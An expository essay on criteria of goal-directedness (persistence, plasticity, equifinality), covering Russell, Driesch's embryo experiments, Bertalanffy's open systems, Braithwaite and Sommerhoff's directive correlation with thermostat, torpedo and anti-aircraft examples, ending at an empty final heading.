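# Persistence, plasticity and equifinality as criteria of goal-directedness

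## Goal-directed systems and the terms needed to describe them

A goal-directed system's behaviour tends towards a particular outcome and continues to do so when circumstances change. Animals and growing embryos are familiar examples. Since the 1940s engineers have also built machines that seem to be goal-directed, such as the Mark 24, an American torpedo that entered service in March 1943. It carried four underwater microphones around its middle. After an aircraft dropped it into the sea, it circled at a preset depth until the noise of a submarine passed a threshold, then a vacuum-tube circuit steered it by the sound. If a current pushed it aside or the submarine turned, the sound at the microphones changed, the rudders moved, and the torpedo swung back towards its target.

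A homing torpedo has no mind, but "it is making for the submarine" describes its path better than any compass bearing does, because the torpedo would have taken a different path if the submarine had been somewhere else. Some philosophers and systems theorists hold that goal-directedness consists in this kind of pattern. On their view, a system has a goal if it returns to its course after a disturbance (persistence), adjusts its means or route (plasticity) and reaches the same end from many starting points (equifinality).

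### Direction without minds or vital forces

Biologists also wanted such an account, because it is hard to describe how an egg develops into a frog, a wound closes, or a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched without mentioning where the process is heading. But explanation by ends, or teleology, had a bad reputation. It was associated with vital forces, non-physical agencies peculiar to living things, which the embryologist Hans Driesch invoked to explain how damaged embryos still form whole animals. It also seemed to require causes that come after their effects, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, thought this was the main reason it had been discredited.

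Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) describe a puzzle about time in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*. Physics places the causes of an event in its past. A goal lies in the future, so it should have no influence on what happens now, yet bacteria, people and organisations all behave as if some distant end state decided their actions. Part of the answer is that the end state need never come about. A knife can be for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, as Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024), so its being for cutting must depend on a fact about the knife as it is now. The same is true of torpedoes. Allied aircraft released 204 Mark 24 torpedoes against submarines, sinking 37 and damaging 18. A torpedo that missed had still been heading for its target, though there was no later hit that could have steered it.

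By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists wanted a notion of goal-directedness that was objective and scientifically useful but free of these associations. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this search through the word "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh introduced in 1958. Biologists could use the word to deny that evolution follows a plan while affirming that organisms pursue ends in their development and daily activity.

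The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell had already described goal-directed activity in detail in a 1945 book. His chapter on it, republished in abridged form by the Nature Institute in 2018 as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, lists five marks. Action stops once the organism reaches the goal. If the organism does not reach it, action usually continues. The action may vary, and if one method fails or falls short, another may replace it or compensate. The organism can reach the same goal from different starting points and in different ways, so the goal is more constant than the method. Finally, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

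Russell's examples are more convincing than the list. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until their number is normal again, and a rabbit with too many destroys the surplus. When an experimenter bled a rabbit and quickly replaced the lost blood by transfusion, neither process began. The northern flicker, a woodpecker, usually lays five to nine eggs, but one in Massachusetts laid 71 in 73 days when an observer removed all but one egg from its nest every day. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, first bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If they keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube repeatedly for ten minutes or more, and finally tears itself loose and swims off. Wounds close by contraction of the tissue underneath and growth of new skin across the top. If a surgeon blocks either process, the other speeds up and the wound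 heals in the usual time. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows another from the edge of the iris, which plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo.

Russell said plainly that none of this requires conscious purpose. But he held that directed activity contains an element of effort or striving that no lifeless system shares and no mechanism can explain, and he saw something like practical judgement in *Stentor's* change of tactics. The Mark 24, which had been in service for two years when his book appeared, also persisted until it found its target and could start from many places, so those two marks cannot distinguish living systems from lifeless ones. Later theorists mostly kept Russell's marks without the striving. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, quotes Russell's summary as the hallmark of a theory meant to cover heat-seeking missiles as well as falcons.

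### Behaviour, mechanism and representation

The three main families of accounts of goal-directedness disagree about what makes it true that a system has a goal. The division follows one that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel drew in 1977, which Okasha reviews.

The first family of accounts starts from human purpose. A system has a goal if it mentally represents some end and acts as it does because of that representation. This resolves the puzzle about time, since the intention comes before the act. The account fits people and perhaps other mammals and birds, but it fits other cases badly, since nothing in a tadpole's genes much resembles a desire to be a frog. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, agreed with Nagel that it fails even for protozoa and plants. Andrew Woodfield had tried to save the account by broadening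 it to require only an inner state suitably like wanting. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, though he thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists' talk of goals contains some anthropomorphism.

A second group of accounts defines goal-directedness by internal mechanism. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it, and by "program" he chiefly meant instructions in DNA. The program exists before the process starts, so again no cause lies in the future. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. He and Suppes also objected that we judge whether a process has a goal by watching it, without seeing the program. Okasha finds this last argument weak, and he is right, because how we recognise a thing is a separate matter from what it consists in. People could tell gold from brass, for example,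 long before they knew about atomic numbers.

Persistence and plasticity belong to the third family of accounts, which identifies a system's goal by its pattern of behaviour. The practical advantage is that anyone can test for this pattern by putting the system in different situations and checking whether its behaviour changes in a way that still brings about the supposed goal. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that this test requires little knowledge of the system's internal workings. It is difficult to apply to goals that a system seldom or never reaches, because there is then no successful pattern to observe. The natural reply is to appeal to what the system would do in other circumstances. This works well enough for the torpedo, since other torpedoes of the same type did hit their targets, but Tugby argues that the obvious versions of the reply, taken as general definitions, either allow counterexamples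 or are uninformative.

The dispute is still open. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds faults in both behavioural and mechanistic approaches and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On its account, ascribing a goal to a system means reporting how well a certain formal model fits it. Okasha raises a related doubt about the older debate, in which Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes are goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against that knowledge. If that knowledge is only a habit of speech, counterexamples are weaker evidence against a definition than they seem.

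### State space, attractors and feedback

Later versions of the behavioural account take their vocabulary from the mathematics of changing systems, which a heated room can illustrate. Suppose the air outside is at −2°C on a winter night. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heater on when the room falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If the heater ran continuously, it would hold the room 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. Suppose also that if the room ever drops below zero, the pipes freeze and the heating fails permanently.

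The state of the room at any moment consists of its temperature, whether the heater is on and whether the pipes are intact. The set of all such combinations is the state space, and the room's path through it over time is its trajectory. A room that starts at 14°C with the heater on warms to 20.5°C, then cycles between 19.5°C and 20.5°C until morning. That cycle is an attractor, a set of states that the system moves towards and then stays near. An attractor can also be a single state at which the system comes to rest.

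Suppose someone now opens a window. This is a perturbation, a change from inside or outside the system that moves it off its course. If the window is open for ten minutes and the room cools to 15°C, the heater brings it back to the cycle. If the window stays open all night, the room falls below zero, the pipes freeze, and the temperature settles at −2°C and stays there even after someone shuts the window. The cold room is a second attractor. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor. Every state above zero with sound pipes is in the basin of the warm cycle, and all other states are in the basin of the cold room. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025) applies the same picture to a person's settled sense of identity, which recovers from a small perturbation but shifts into another basin after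 a large one. It compares this with ecosystems that have more than one stable condition.

The surroundings and the settings determine which attractors exist. If it were −10°C outside, the heater could hold the room at 15°C at best, and the cycle around 20°C would no longer exist. Turning the dial down to 16°C also moves the attractor, whereas opening a window changes the room's temperature but leaves the attractor where it was.

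The thermostat works by negative feedback, in which a measured deviation from a set value triggers action that reduces the deviation. (A heater that burned harder as the room got warmer would be an example of positive feedback, and would drive the temperature away from any set value.) Negative feedback acts only after a deviation has occurred. Busseniers and colleagues mention two devices without that drawback. Buffering uses a reserve to absorb the shock, as thick stone walls do for heat. Feedforward control acts before the perturbation takes effect, as when a controller starts the heater early because frost is forecast. Some attractors need no controller. With its pipes frozen, the room still drifts to the outdoor temperature from any starting temperature, and returns to it after someone lights a stove for an hour, although no part of the room measures or corrects anything.

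### The criteria and the recurring cases

Persistence is the tendency of a system to return to a course towards its goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the capacity to reach a goal by different routes or means, or from different starting positions. Equifinality is arrival at the same final state from different initial states. Authors differ on whether plasticity concerns routes or starting positions, so the term overlaps with equifinality. Tugby's definition of plasticity allows either. Tugby counts a change as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated, so a ripple that leaves a torpedo on course is not evidence of persistence. Busseniers and colleagues illustrate compensation by comparing a leaf and a sailing boat in the same wind. The leaf goes wherever the wind blows, while the boat can zigzag to a harbour upwind.

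In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) adds concerted action and negative feedback to persistence, plasticity and equifinality, and argues that a certain kind of attractor accounts for all five. A system can meet these criteria to different degrees, since it may withstand many disturbances or few. The Mark 24 torpedo, for example, had limited persistence. It ran for about ten minutes at 12 knots, which was fast enough to overtake a submerged U-boat but not one on the surface.

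All three criteria apply to the behaviour of the whole system, whatever its parts are like. In an old thermostat, the sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The strip, switch, heater and room together bring the temperature back to 20°C, which neither the strip nor the heater does alone. The parts of another system might be nerve cells or lines of code, and no individual part has to have the goal or represent it.

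A few cases recur in the discussion. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the inside and rolls back when someone flicks it, so it seems to meet the criteria, though hardly anyone would say it has a goal. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by measuring and correcting, and a homing torpedo steers toward a moving target in the same way. A planner, which may be a person or a program, represents its goal and works out a sequence of steps in advance. If the sequence fails, it replans, meaning it chooses a new one. A retrying pipeline is a program that passes a task through several steps, some of which AI models carry out, checks the results, and repeats a step when the check fails. This loop looks like the thermostat's, but a retry may only repeat the same action without correcting it. Russell once watched a pair of sparrows build a nest in the gutter of his house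 and rebuild it in the same place each time someone cleared it away.

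## Equifinality and plasticity: the same end from different starts and by different routes

### Driesch's sea urchin embryos

When the German embryologist Hans Driesch began experimenting on sea urchins in 1891, a leading theory was that an egg contains a complicated structure with a part for each part of the future body. August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux thought this structure was in the nucleus and that each cell division split it up, so that the first division might separate the parts for the right half of the body from those for the left. Roux had evidence from an experiment in which he killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo.

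Driesch tried the same thing on sea urchins by a cruder method, shaking two-cell embryos until one cell died or the two separated. At first each surviving cell developed as Roux would have predicted. It produced eight cells where a whole embryo would have had sixteen, and the eight formed a hemisphere, like half of a normal embryo. By evening the hemisphere had about 200 cells and its rim had begun to bend inwards. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Driesch still expected half-embryos that night. Over the next days he found small but complete hollow balls of cells, and then complete larvae, normal except in size. One cell from a four-cell embryo could also make a whole larva, and so could three of the four together.

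In another experiment Driesch left the eggs whole and squeezed them between glass plates, so that the first eight or sixteen cells lay in one flat sheet instead of in layers. This rearranged the nuclei. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* explains that some nuclei that would normally have ended up in the future inner tissue now lay in the future outer tissue. If cell division gave each nucleus a different part of the instructions for development, the larvae should have been disordered, but they were normal. Driesch concluded that a cell's fate depends largely on its position in the whole.

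Some embryos can't do this. Separated cells of comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, grow into half-animals. The American biologist T. H. Morgan repeated Roux's needle experiment on frog embryos and found that the surviving cell made half an embryo if he left it alone but could make a whole one if he turned it over. In 1910 Jesse McClendon got Driesch's result with frogs.

### Why Driesch became a vitalist

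Driesch argued for his vital force by elimination. He first ruled out outside influences, because nothing in the surrounding water marks where a gut or a skeleton should form. He then ruled out the breakdown of some complex chemical in the egg. A skeleton is made of one material but has parts of many shapes, so differences in chemical composition cannot explain the shapes. The remaining explanation was a machine, by which he meant any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a definite effect.

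Driesch argued that no machine could direct this development. A larva's structure varies in all three dimensions, so a machine that builds one must have a definite three-dimensional structure. But any sufficiently large fragment of the early embryo can build a whole larva, so every such fragment must contain the complete machine. The experimenter can cut anywhere, so these fragments overlap, and the same bit of tissue would have to be one component of the machine in one fragment and a different component in another. Driesch thought this absurd and inferred that a non-physical factor directs development. He called it entelechy, a term he took from Aristotle.

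Driesch's argument by elimination fails because his list of alternatives was too short. Almost every cell of an animal carries a full copy of the animal's DNA, which is close to the arrangement he thought absurd. What a cell does with that DNA can depend on signals from its neighbours or on the concentration of a substance that varies across the embryo, and cutting the embryo in two changes both. Charles Child's gradients, Hans Spemann's induction fields and Lewis Wolpert's positional information were all attempts to solve Driesch's problem without entelechy.

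### Bertalanffy's open systems

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy gave a more general reply in *General System Theory* (1968). He took equifinality to be the main support for Driesch's vitalism, but argued that equifinality follows from ordinary physics in a large class of systems. He called a system open if it exchanges matter with its surroundings, as every living thing does when it feeds and excretes. An open system may settle into a steady state, in which material keeps passing through while the amounts inside stay constant.

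The simplest case is a vessel with one substance in it. Suppose that a pump adds the substance at a constant rate *a*, and that a reaction uses it up at a rate proportional to the amount present, *x*. Then

dx/dt = a − kx

where *k* is the fraction used up per unit of time. Let *a* be 10 grams an hour and *k* be 0.5 per hour. An empty vessel gains 10 grams an hour, because there is nothing yet to use up. A vessel with 100 grams in it loses 50 grams an hour and gains 10, so its content falls. At 20 grams the gain and the loss are equal and the amount stops changing. The solution of the equation is

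x(t) = 20 + (x₀ − 20)e^(−0.5t)

where x₀ is the starting amount. The starting amount appears only in the second term, which shrinks towards zero.

| Hours | Start at 0 g | Start at 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

The two vessels begin 100 grams apart, and after ten hours they differ by about 0.7 grams. In dynamical terms, 20 grams is an attractor, and every possible starting amount lies in its basin. Each vessel also recovers from perturbations. If someone adds 30 grams after it has settled, about 0.2 grams of that remain ten hours later.

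The equation also bears on the puzzle of how a future state could influence the present. If it is rewritten as dx/dt = 0.5(20 − x), the rate of change seems to depend on the distance to a final amount that the vessel has not yet reached. But the 20 is only *a* divided by *k*, and both are facts about the pump and the reaction now. Von Bertalanffy made this point with a formula for animal growth, in which an animal's length at any age seems to depend on its final length. He remarked that physicists use such formulas all the time and nobody credits their systems with foresight. Biologists found them uncanny because they compared living things with people who plan.

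In a sealed vessel, by contrast, the final amounts depend on the initial ones. Suppose the vessel holds a substance with two forms, A and B, which turn into each other at equal rates. If it starts with 30 grams of A, it ends with 15 grams of each form, and if it starts with 100 grams, it ends with 50 of each. Nothing enters or leaves, so the total stays the same. Von Bertalanffy generalised this into a theorem about closed systems. Some quantity, such as total mass, stays constant in a closed system, so the final amounts cannot all be independent of the initial ones.

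Von Bertalanffy's theorem is weaker than his slogan that initial conditions fix the final state of a closed system but not that of an open one. The sealed vessel is closed, yet it ends with 15 grams of each form whether the original 30 grams were all A or all B, so it is equifinal among starts with the same total. Some open systems also lack a single end state. Von Bertalanffy noted that some grow without limit and some oscillate, and he could prove equifinality only for special cases, chiefly those with linear equations like the one above. The heated room is open because it exchanges heat with the outdoors, but it has two attractors, one warm and one cold.

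### How far the reply answers Driesch

In Driesch's experiments half an embryo makes a small larva with the right proportions, whereas the vessel always ends with the same amount. Von Bertalanffy's second model comes closer to this. A substance enters a cell at a rate proportional to the difference between its concentrations outside and inside. Some of it turns reversibly into a storage form, as sugar does into starch, and some breaks down into waste that leaves the cell. In the steady state the ratio between the three substances depends only on the rates of reaction and outflow. If the concentration outside is doubled, the cell ends up with twice as much of all three, in the same proportions.

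The same model shows a limited kind of compensation. If the outside concentration is 30, the rate constant for entry is 1 and the rate constant for breakdown is 0.5, the inside concentration settles at 20. If a stimulus doubles the rate constant for breakdown, the inside concentration falls, but this widens the difference between outside and inside, so the substance flows in faster. The inside concentration settles at 15, whereas with a fixed inflow it would have dropped to 10. When the stimulus stops, the concentration returns to 20.

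Whole animals can also reach the same end by different routes. Von Bertalanffy reproduced a growth curve from an experiment that halted rats' growth on the 50th day by withholding vitamins. Once back on a normal diet, the rats reached the usual adult weight by a different course. In his theory, an animal grows as long as it builds up more tissue than it breaks down, and the weight at which the two balance does not depend on its birth weight.

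Von Bertalanffy's general equations do not explain how a sea urchin makes a gut, and he conceded that they do not explain particular phenomena of life. Driesch thought no machine could account for shape, and the contents of a well-stirred vessel have amounts and ratios but no shape. The equations do show that a system can reach the same end from different starts without breaking the laws of physics, so equifinality alone does not imply a vital force. Equifinality alone is also weak evidence of a goal, since a vessel with a pump has it.

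### Equifinality, feedback and purpose

Von Bertalanffy thought that the vessel, a thermostat and a person with a plan were directed in different ways, and he blamed much of the confusion about teleology on treating such cases as the same. Fur is merely useful to an animal in the cold and involves no process directed toward an end. Any system that settles into a final state can be described as if that state guided it. Other processes reach a result because a structure channels them, as in a machine, and he included feedback among these. He treated equifinality as a separate kind of directedness, which arises from the interaction of processes that no fixed structure steers. True purpose requires foresight, which he considered characteristic of human behaviour. He thought vitalists had explained embryonic development by a foresight that embryos lack.

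Feedback needs a receptor, a channel for its message and an effector such as a heater or a muscle. The vessel has none of these; the substance simply disappears faster when there is more of it. Von Bertalanffy held that an embryo's earliest regulation is of this kind. As the animal develops, fixed structures take over more of its regulation, which makes it more efficient but less able to recover from arbitrary damage.

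The distinction is real, but it concerns mechanism, and a record of the vessel's behaviour might not reveal it. Suppose an engineer builds a second vessel with a sensor and a controller that adds or removes the substance at a rate of 0.5(20 − x) grams an hour. Its content would follow the same curves. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to change something other than the amount. If the pump on the first vessel speeds up to 15 grams an hour, the content settles at 30 grams. If someone attaches an extra pump to the second vessel, the controller starts removing the substance once the content passes 20 grams. This simple controller would not bring the content all the way back to 20 grams, but a better one could.

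*Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Joslyn's encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, uses a different criterion. It accepts that a stable equilibrium is equifinal, just as a goal-directed system is, but holds that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without work, while a goal-directed system must intervene to reach and keep a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. The pumped vessel fits neither description well. It needs a constant supply of material and energy to stay at 20 grams, so it is not at rest. But the pump runs at the same speed whatever the vessel contains, so nothing intervenes when the amount is wrong. Doing work is therefore not enough to make a system goal-directed, because the work must also respond to deviations from the goal.

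### Braithwaite's plasticity

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed in his 1947 paper *Teleological Explanation* that goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning that it reaches the goal under a variety of circumstances. The larger the variety, the greater the plasticity. A rat that finds the food in a maze from eight of its ten doors is more plastic in this respect than one that finds it from only three. The definition therefore turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree and applies equally to rats, embryos and machines.

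It also requires some way of judging how large a variety is, and Woodfield saw a difficulty here. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates it with a defective rat that finds the food from a single starting state and otherwise wanders about. Change one molecule in that state and the rat still finds the food, so there are now two successful starting states. By describing the start finely enough, anyone could make the rat look as plastic as they liked. Kodaj replies that the start, the route and the end must all be described at the same level of detail. This rules out the trick because the finer description would also split the single end state into many. It does not settle which level of detail is right, however. Nor can variety be measured by counting starting states, since the vessel has infinitely many starting amounts between 19 and 21 grams and also infinitely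 many between 0 and 100. Numerical measures of plasticity need a yardstick such as the width of the range.

### Different starts and different routes

"A variety of circumstances" can mean that the system starts in different states, as Driesch's separated cells did, or that it reaches the end by different routes from the same state. His squeezed eggs started whole, like any others, and reached the normal larva through an abnormal sequence of divisions. Kodaj reserves the word "plastic" for variety in the starts and treats a detour around an obstacle as persistence. Tugby, like Nagel before him, uses it for variety in both starts and routes. The choice matters because a system can have a great deal of one kind of variety and almost none of the other.

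*Folk-Psychological Explanations* asks the reader to suppose that a simple causal link controls a chameleon's tongue, with a nearby fly triggering it and the fly's position determining its direction. The chameleon's behaviour is then plastic with regard to starts, because it catches flies in many different places. But it has only one means of catching them, and the link would provide no other if the tongue were stuck. The paper argues that thoughtful people who learned this would take it as evidence against explaining the behaviour by what the chameleon wants and thinks. That seems right about wants and thoughts. It does not refute Braithwaite, who offered a criterion for behaviour, but it does suggest that many starts alone do little to distinguish a goal-seeker from a simple reflex.

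An animal might be able to reach a goal by many routes but from only one starting place. Imagine a rat that an experimenter has trained to reach food from a single door. If the usual corridor is blocked, it takes another. If there is a hurdle, it climbs over, and if the floor is flooded, it swims. But if it starts at any other door, it makes no attempt to reach the food. Kodaj would deny that this rat is directed at feeding, since he requires both a wide range of starts and the ability to get past obstacles. This seems too strict. The rat's behaviour at the first door is hard to describe without mentioning the food, and its failure elsewhere shows only that it pursues the goal in a narrow set of conditions.

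If a system obeys deterministic laws and "start" means the complete state of the rat and the maze together, each start leads along exactly one path. A maze with a blocked corridor is then a different start from a maze with an open one, so any difference in route comes from a difference in start. The same start can lead to different routes only if "start" refers to the rat alone and the maze counts as its surroundings, or if something disturbs the rat along the way. The distinction between different starts and different routes therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

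Once the boundary is fixed, the two capacities require different experiments. An experimenter tests for equifinality by changing only the starting state, and for plasticity of route by keeping the starting state the same and blocking the usual route. Moving the rat from door to door with every corridor open would not show whether it could find another way round.

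## Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Braithwaite's definition counts the circumstances in which an animal reaches its goal, but leaves out how its behaviour changes between them. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology who worked in England, made that change the centre of his account in *Analytical Biology* (1950). *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes an example from one of his later books, in which a rat has learned where the food is in a maze. If someone floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, it swims to the food. Swimming takes different muscle movements, so a learned chain of movements cannot explain the rat's success. Sommerhoff concluded that a list of an animal's responses in different experiments is a list of goals rather than movements.

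The rat succeeds because its movement matches the state of the maze. It walks when the floor is dry and swims when the water is deep, and either movement would fail in the other condition. Sommerhoff called such a match directive correlation when the two things that match share an earlier cause.

### The definition

The definition relates four things at three times. At time t₀ the coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common") has some value. At a later time t₁ there are a response R and a circumstance E. At t₂ the focal condition G either occurs or fails to occur. R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if the coenetic variable has a range of possible values for which the following holds:

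- Any change in the coenetic variable within the range changes both R and E.
- An R and an E that result from the same value of the coenetic variable together bring about G.
- An R and an E that result from different values do not bring about G.

An automatic anti-aircraft gun fits this pattern. Suppose an aircraft crosses the gun's field of fire at 100 metres a second and a shell takes five seconds to reach it, so the gun has to aim 500 metres ahead. At t₀ an instrument measures the aircraft's speed, by t₁ a motor has turned the barrel and the gun fires, and at t₂ the shell and the aircraft reach the same place. The speed at t₀ is the coenetic variable, because it affects both how far ahead the gun aims (R) and how fast the aircraft is flying when the gun fires (E). If the aircraft had been flying at 120 metres a second, the gun would have aimed 600 metres ahead and still hit it. Each aim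 would miss by 100 metres if the aircraft were flying at the other speed.

The barrel points to the right place because the aircraft's earlier speed affected both the gun and the aircraft's later position, so no cause lies in the future. The definition also allows for a moving target. W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam's angle to the ground varies widely while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

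If the pilot turns after the gun has fired, the shell misses, because the aircraft's speed at t₀ no longer determines its position at t₂ and the gun can no longer correct the shot. A homing torpedo can cope with a turn because it keeps detecting the submarine's sound. Each new sound acts as a new coenetic variable, which affects the rudders and also indicates where the submarine will be a moment later. Persistence through repeated disturbances therefore requires a series of directive correlations, each with its own starting time.

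### A heated room

Suppose a room loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. Keeping it at 20°C takes 4 kW when the outdoor temperature is 0°C, 2 kW at 10°C and 1 kW at 15°C. At ten in the evening a sensor on the outside wall measures the temperature, and a few minutes later a controller sets the heater to the power needed. The heater's power and the outdoor temperature then stay the same until morning.

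The coenetic variable is the outdoor temperature at ten, R is the heater's power, and E is the outdoor temperature once the heater is running. The focal condition G is that the room is at 20°C in the morning. The table gives the room's morning temperature for every combination of weather and power.

| Outdoor temperature | Heater at 1 kW | Heater at 2 kW | Heater at 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 5°C | 10°C | 20°C |
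| 10°C | 15°C | 20°C | 30°C |
| 15°C | 20°C | 25°C | 35°C |

Of the nine combinations of setting and weather, only the three that the controller produces give 20°C. The right setting depends on the weather, since 4 kW is correct on a freezing night and far too much on a mild one.

### What would have happened otherwise

If the heater has jammed at 2 kW, the room is still at 20°C after a night at 10°C, as it would be with a working controller, so a record of that night could not reveal the fault. The two heaters differ in what they would have done in other weather. If the night had been freezing, the jammed heater would have left the room at 10°C, while the controller would have kept it at 20°C.

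Sommerhoff's definition is counterfactual because it depends on these alternatives. A single success doesn't establish directive correlation, and neither does a month of successes if every night was at 10°C. The evidence has to come from nights with different temperatures, or from inspecting the controller to find out what it would do on them. A single failure is weak evidence against directive correlation. If a night is too cold for the heater, the room will be cold in the morning, but the directive correlation over milder nights remains.

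The definition faces Tugby's difficulty about goals that a system never reaches. If all the gun's shells fall short, no combination of aim and speed produces a hit, so the gun is not directively correlated with respect to hitting aircraft, however well it tracks them. A defender of the definition could choose a nearer focal condition, such as the shell setting off in the right direction. The gun satisfies the definition for that outcome, but the definition still does not support the more natural description that the gun is meant to hit aircraft.

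### Why R and E must be independent

Sommerhoff also required R and E to be independent variables, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of the other. Without this requirement, a see-saw would count as directed towards keeping its middle at a constant height. When a child pushes the left end down by 30 centimetres, the right end rises by 30 centimetres and the middle stays at the same height. The push affects both ends, each position of the left end has a matching position of the right end, and the middle would move if the positions did not match. But the plank is rigid and turns on a fixed pivot, so mismatched positions cannot occur and there is no coordination to explain.

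If two people hold a plank by its ends, without a pivot, each can lift their end independently. It is therefore a real achievement if one lowers their end whenever the other raises theirs, so that the middle stays level with a mark on the wall.

Independence here means that R and E vary together because of a particular link and could vary separately without it. They cannot be statistically unrelated, since the definition requires them to vary together. If someone disconnects the outdoor sensor and sets the heater by hand, it can run at 4 kW on a 15°C night. But someone could also saw through the see-saw's pivot. Sommerhoff needs a reason to treat the sensor's wire as removable and the pivot as fixed, and his definition gives none. The usual reason would be that the wire belongs to a controller and the pivot does not, but that assumes the distinction the definition was supposed to explain.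 Nagel's account has a similar condition and faces a similar question.

### Degrees

Directive correlation is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the range of the coenetic variable. A heater with a maximum power of 5 kW can keep a room at 20°C when the outdoor temperature is anywhere from −5°C to 20°C. A 2 kW heater can keep the same room at 20°C only when the outdoor temperature is from 10°C to 20°C. The larger heater has the higher degree of directive correlation, even though both have the same type of controller.

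This provides the measure that Braithwaite's definition lacked, because the range is that of a named variable and has a unit. But degrees of directive correlation can be compared only when the coenetic variable is the same. The heater's range is in degrees Celsius and the gun's is in metres per second, and the definition gives no way to convert between them.

Ashby derived a limit on such systems, which he called the law of requisite variety. He imagined a game in which one player chooses a row from a table of outcomes and the other, having seen the choice, picks a column. If no column contains the same outcome twice, the second player cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

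The heating table is a game of this sort, in which the weather sets the row and the controller sets the column. If the 1 kW setting breaks, the controller has only two settings for three kinds of night. Three divided by two is one and a half, so there must be at least two different morning temperatures. The best the controller can do is 20°C on the two colder nights and 25°C on the mildest. A system therefore cannot widen its range just by sensing more, because it also needs enough different responses.

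### Action, learning and evolution

The definition does not fix how long before the response the coenetic variable must act. Sommerhoff used this freedom to bring action, learning and evolution under one concept. When a mouse sees a cat and runs to its hole, the interval is about a second. The cat's position affects both which direction the mouse runs and the danger it is in.

In learning, the interval may be weeks. Suppose an experimenter always put the food at the left end of a maze during training and has left it there since. The food's position during training affects both where the food is today and, through the rat's memory, which way the rat turns. If the food had been on the right, the rat would now turn right and still eat. Some slow bodily changes fit the same pattern. Ashby mentions that people who live at high altitude develop more red blood cells, which helps maintain the oxygen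 supply to their tissues. The move to the mountains is the coenetic variable, and both the thin air and the extra red blood cells follow from it.

In evolution the interval covers many generations. A cold climate favoured animals with thick fur, and their descendants inherited it. If the climate has stayed cold, those descendants also face cold winters. The focal condition is that they survive the winter. Had the climate been milder, both the fur and the winters would have been different. The fur suits the winters because both depend on the past climate, so no foresight is involved. If the climate has since warmed, the past climate no longer predicts the present winters, and the fur no longer suits them.

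Von Bertalanffy had used fur as his example of something that is useful but involves no process directed towards an end. He was right about the lifetime of an animal whose coat never changes, because its fur does not vary with the weather and so is not a response to it. Under Sommerhoff's definition, fur shows directedness only over the longer period, and that directedness belongs to a line of descent rather than to any one animal. The two views are compatible as long as a claim of directive correlation specifies its time span.

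Ashby connected the long and short spans. In his account of mammals, the genes build an initial regulator in the embryo's brain. After birth, this regulator uses information from the environment to shape a second one in the cerebral cortex. The adult can then match its behaviour to far more circumstances than the genes could have specified directly.

### Directive correlation without feedback

Directive correlation does not require feedback, because the controller with the outdoor sensor satisfies Sommerhoff's definition without measuring the room's temperature. Ashby's mouse does not need feedback either, since it runs when it sees the cat, before it feels the claws.

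The outdoor sensor detects only one kind of disturbance. If someone leaves a window open on a 10°C night, the room now loses 0.4 kW per degree, but the controller still supplies 2 kW, so the room falls to 15°C. The heater is directively correlated with the weather but not with the state of the window.

A thermostat inside the room responds to both. If it switches a 5 kW heater on and off, the heater has to run 80 per cent of the time at 0°C, 40 per cent at 10°C and 20 per cent at 15°C. Opening the window at 10°C raises the share from 40 to 80 per cent. The thermostat also satisfies the definition if R is the share of time the heater runs and G allows for a small swing around 20°C.

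A drawback of all negative feedback is delay. Ashby's example is a heated water-bath, which cannot compensate for a cold flask before someone puts it in. He argued that a regulator that responds only to its own error can never be perfect, because the error is its only source of information about the disturbance, and it receives less of that information the better it suppresses the error.

One example is a controller that supplies 2 kW for every degree the room is below 20°C. At outdoor temperatures of 0°C, 10°C and 15°C, the room settles at about 18.2°C, 19.1°C and 19.5°C. The weather still affects the room somewhat, but much less than it would with a fixed heater. A more elaborate controller that keeps raising the power while the room is below 20°C can bring it back to 20°C in steady weather.

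The definition does not require feedback, so it also admits some very simple mechanisms. The chameleon whose tongue is controlled by a single causal link satisfies it. The fly's position a moment earlier affects both where the tongue goes and where the fly is, and the chameleon catches the fly only if the two match. Directive correlation thus requires a response that varies with the circumstances, but not a second method for when the usual one fails.

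### Reception and later use

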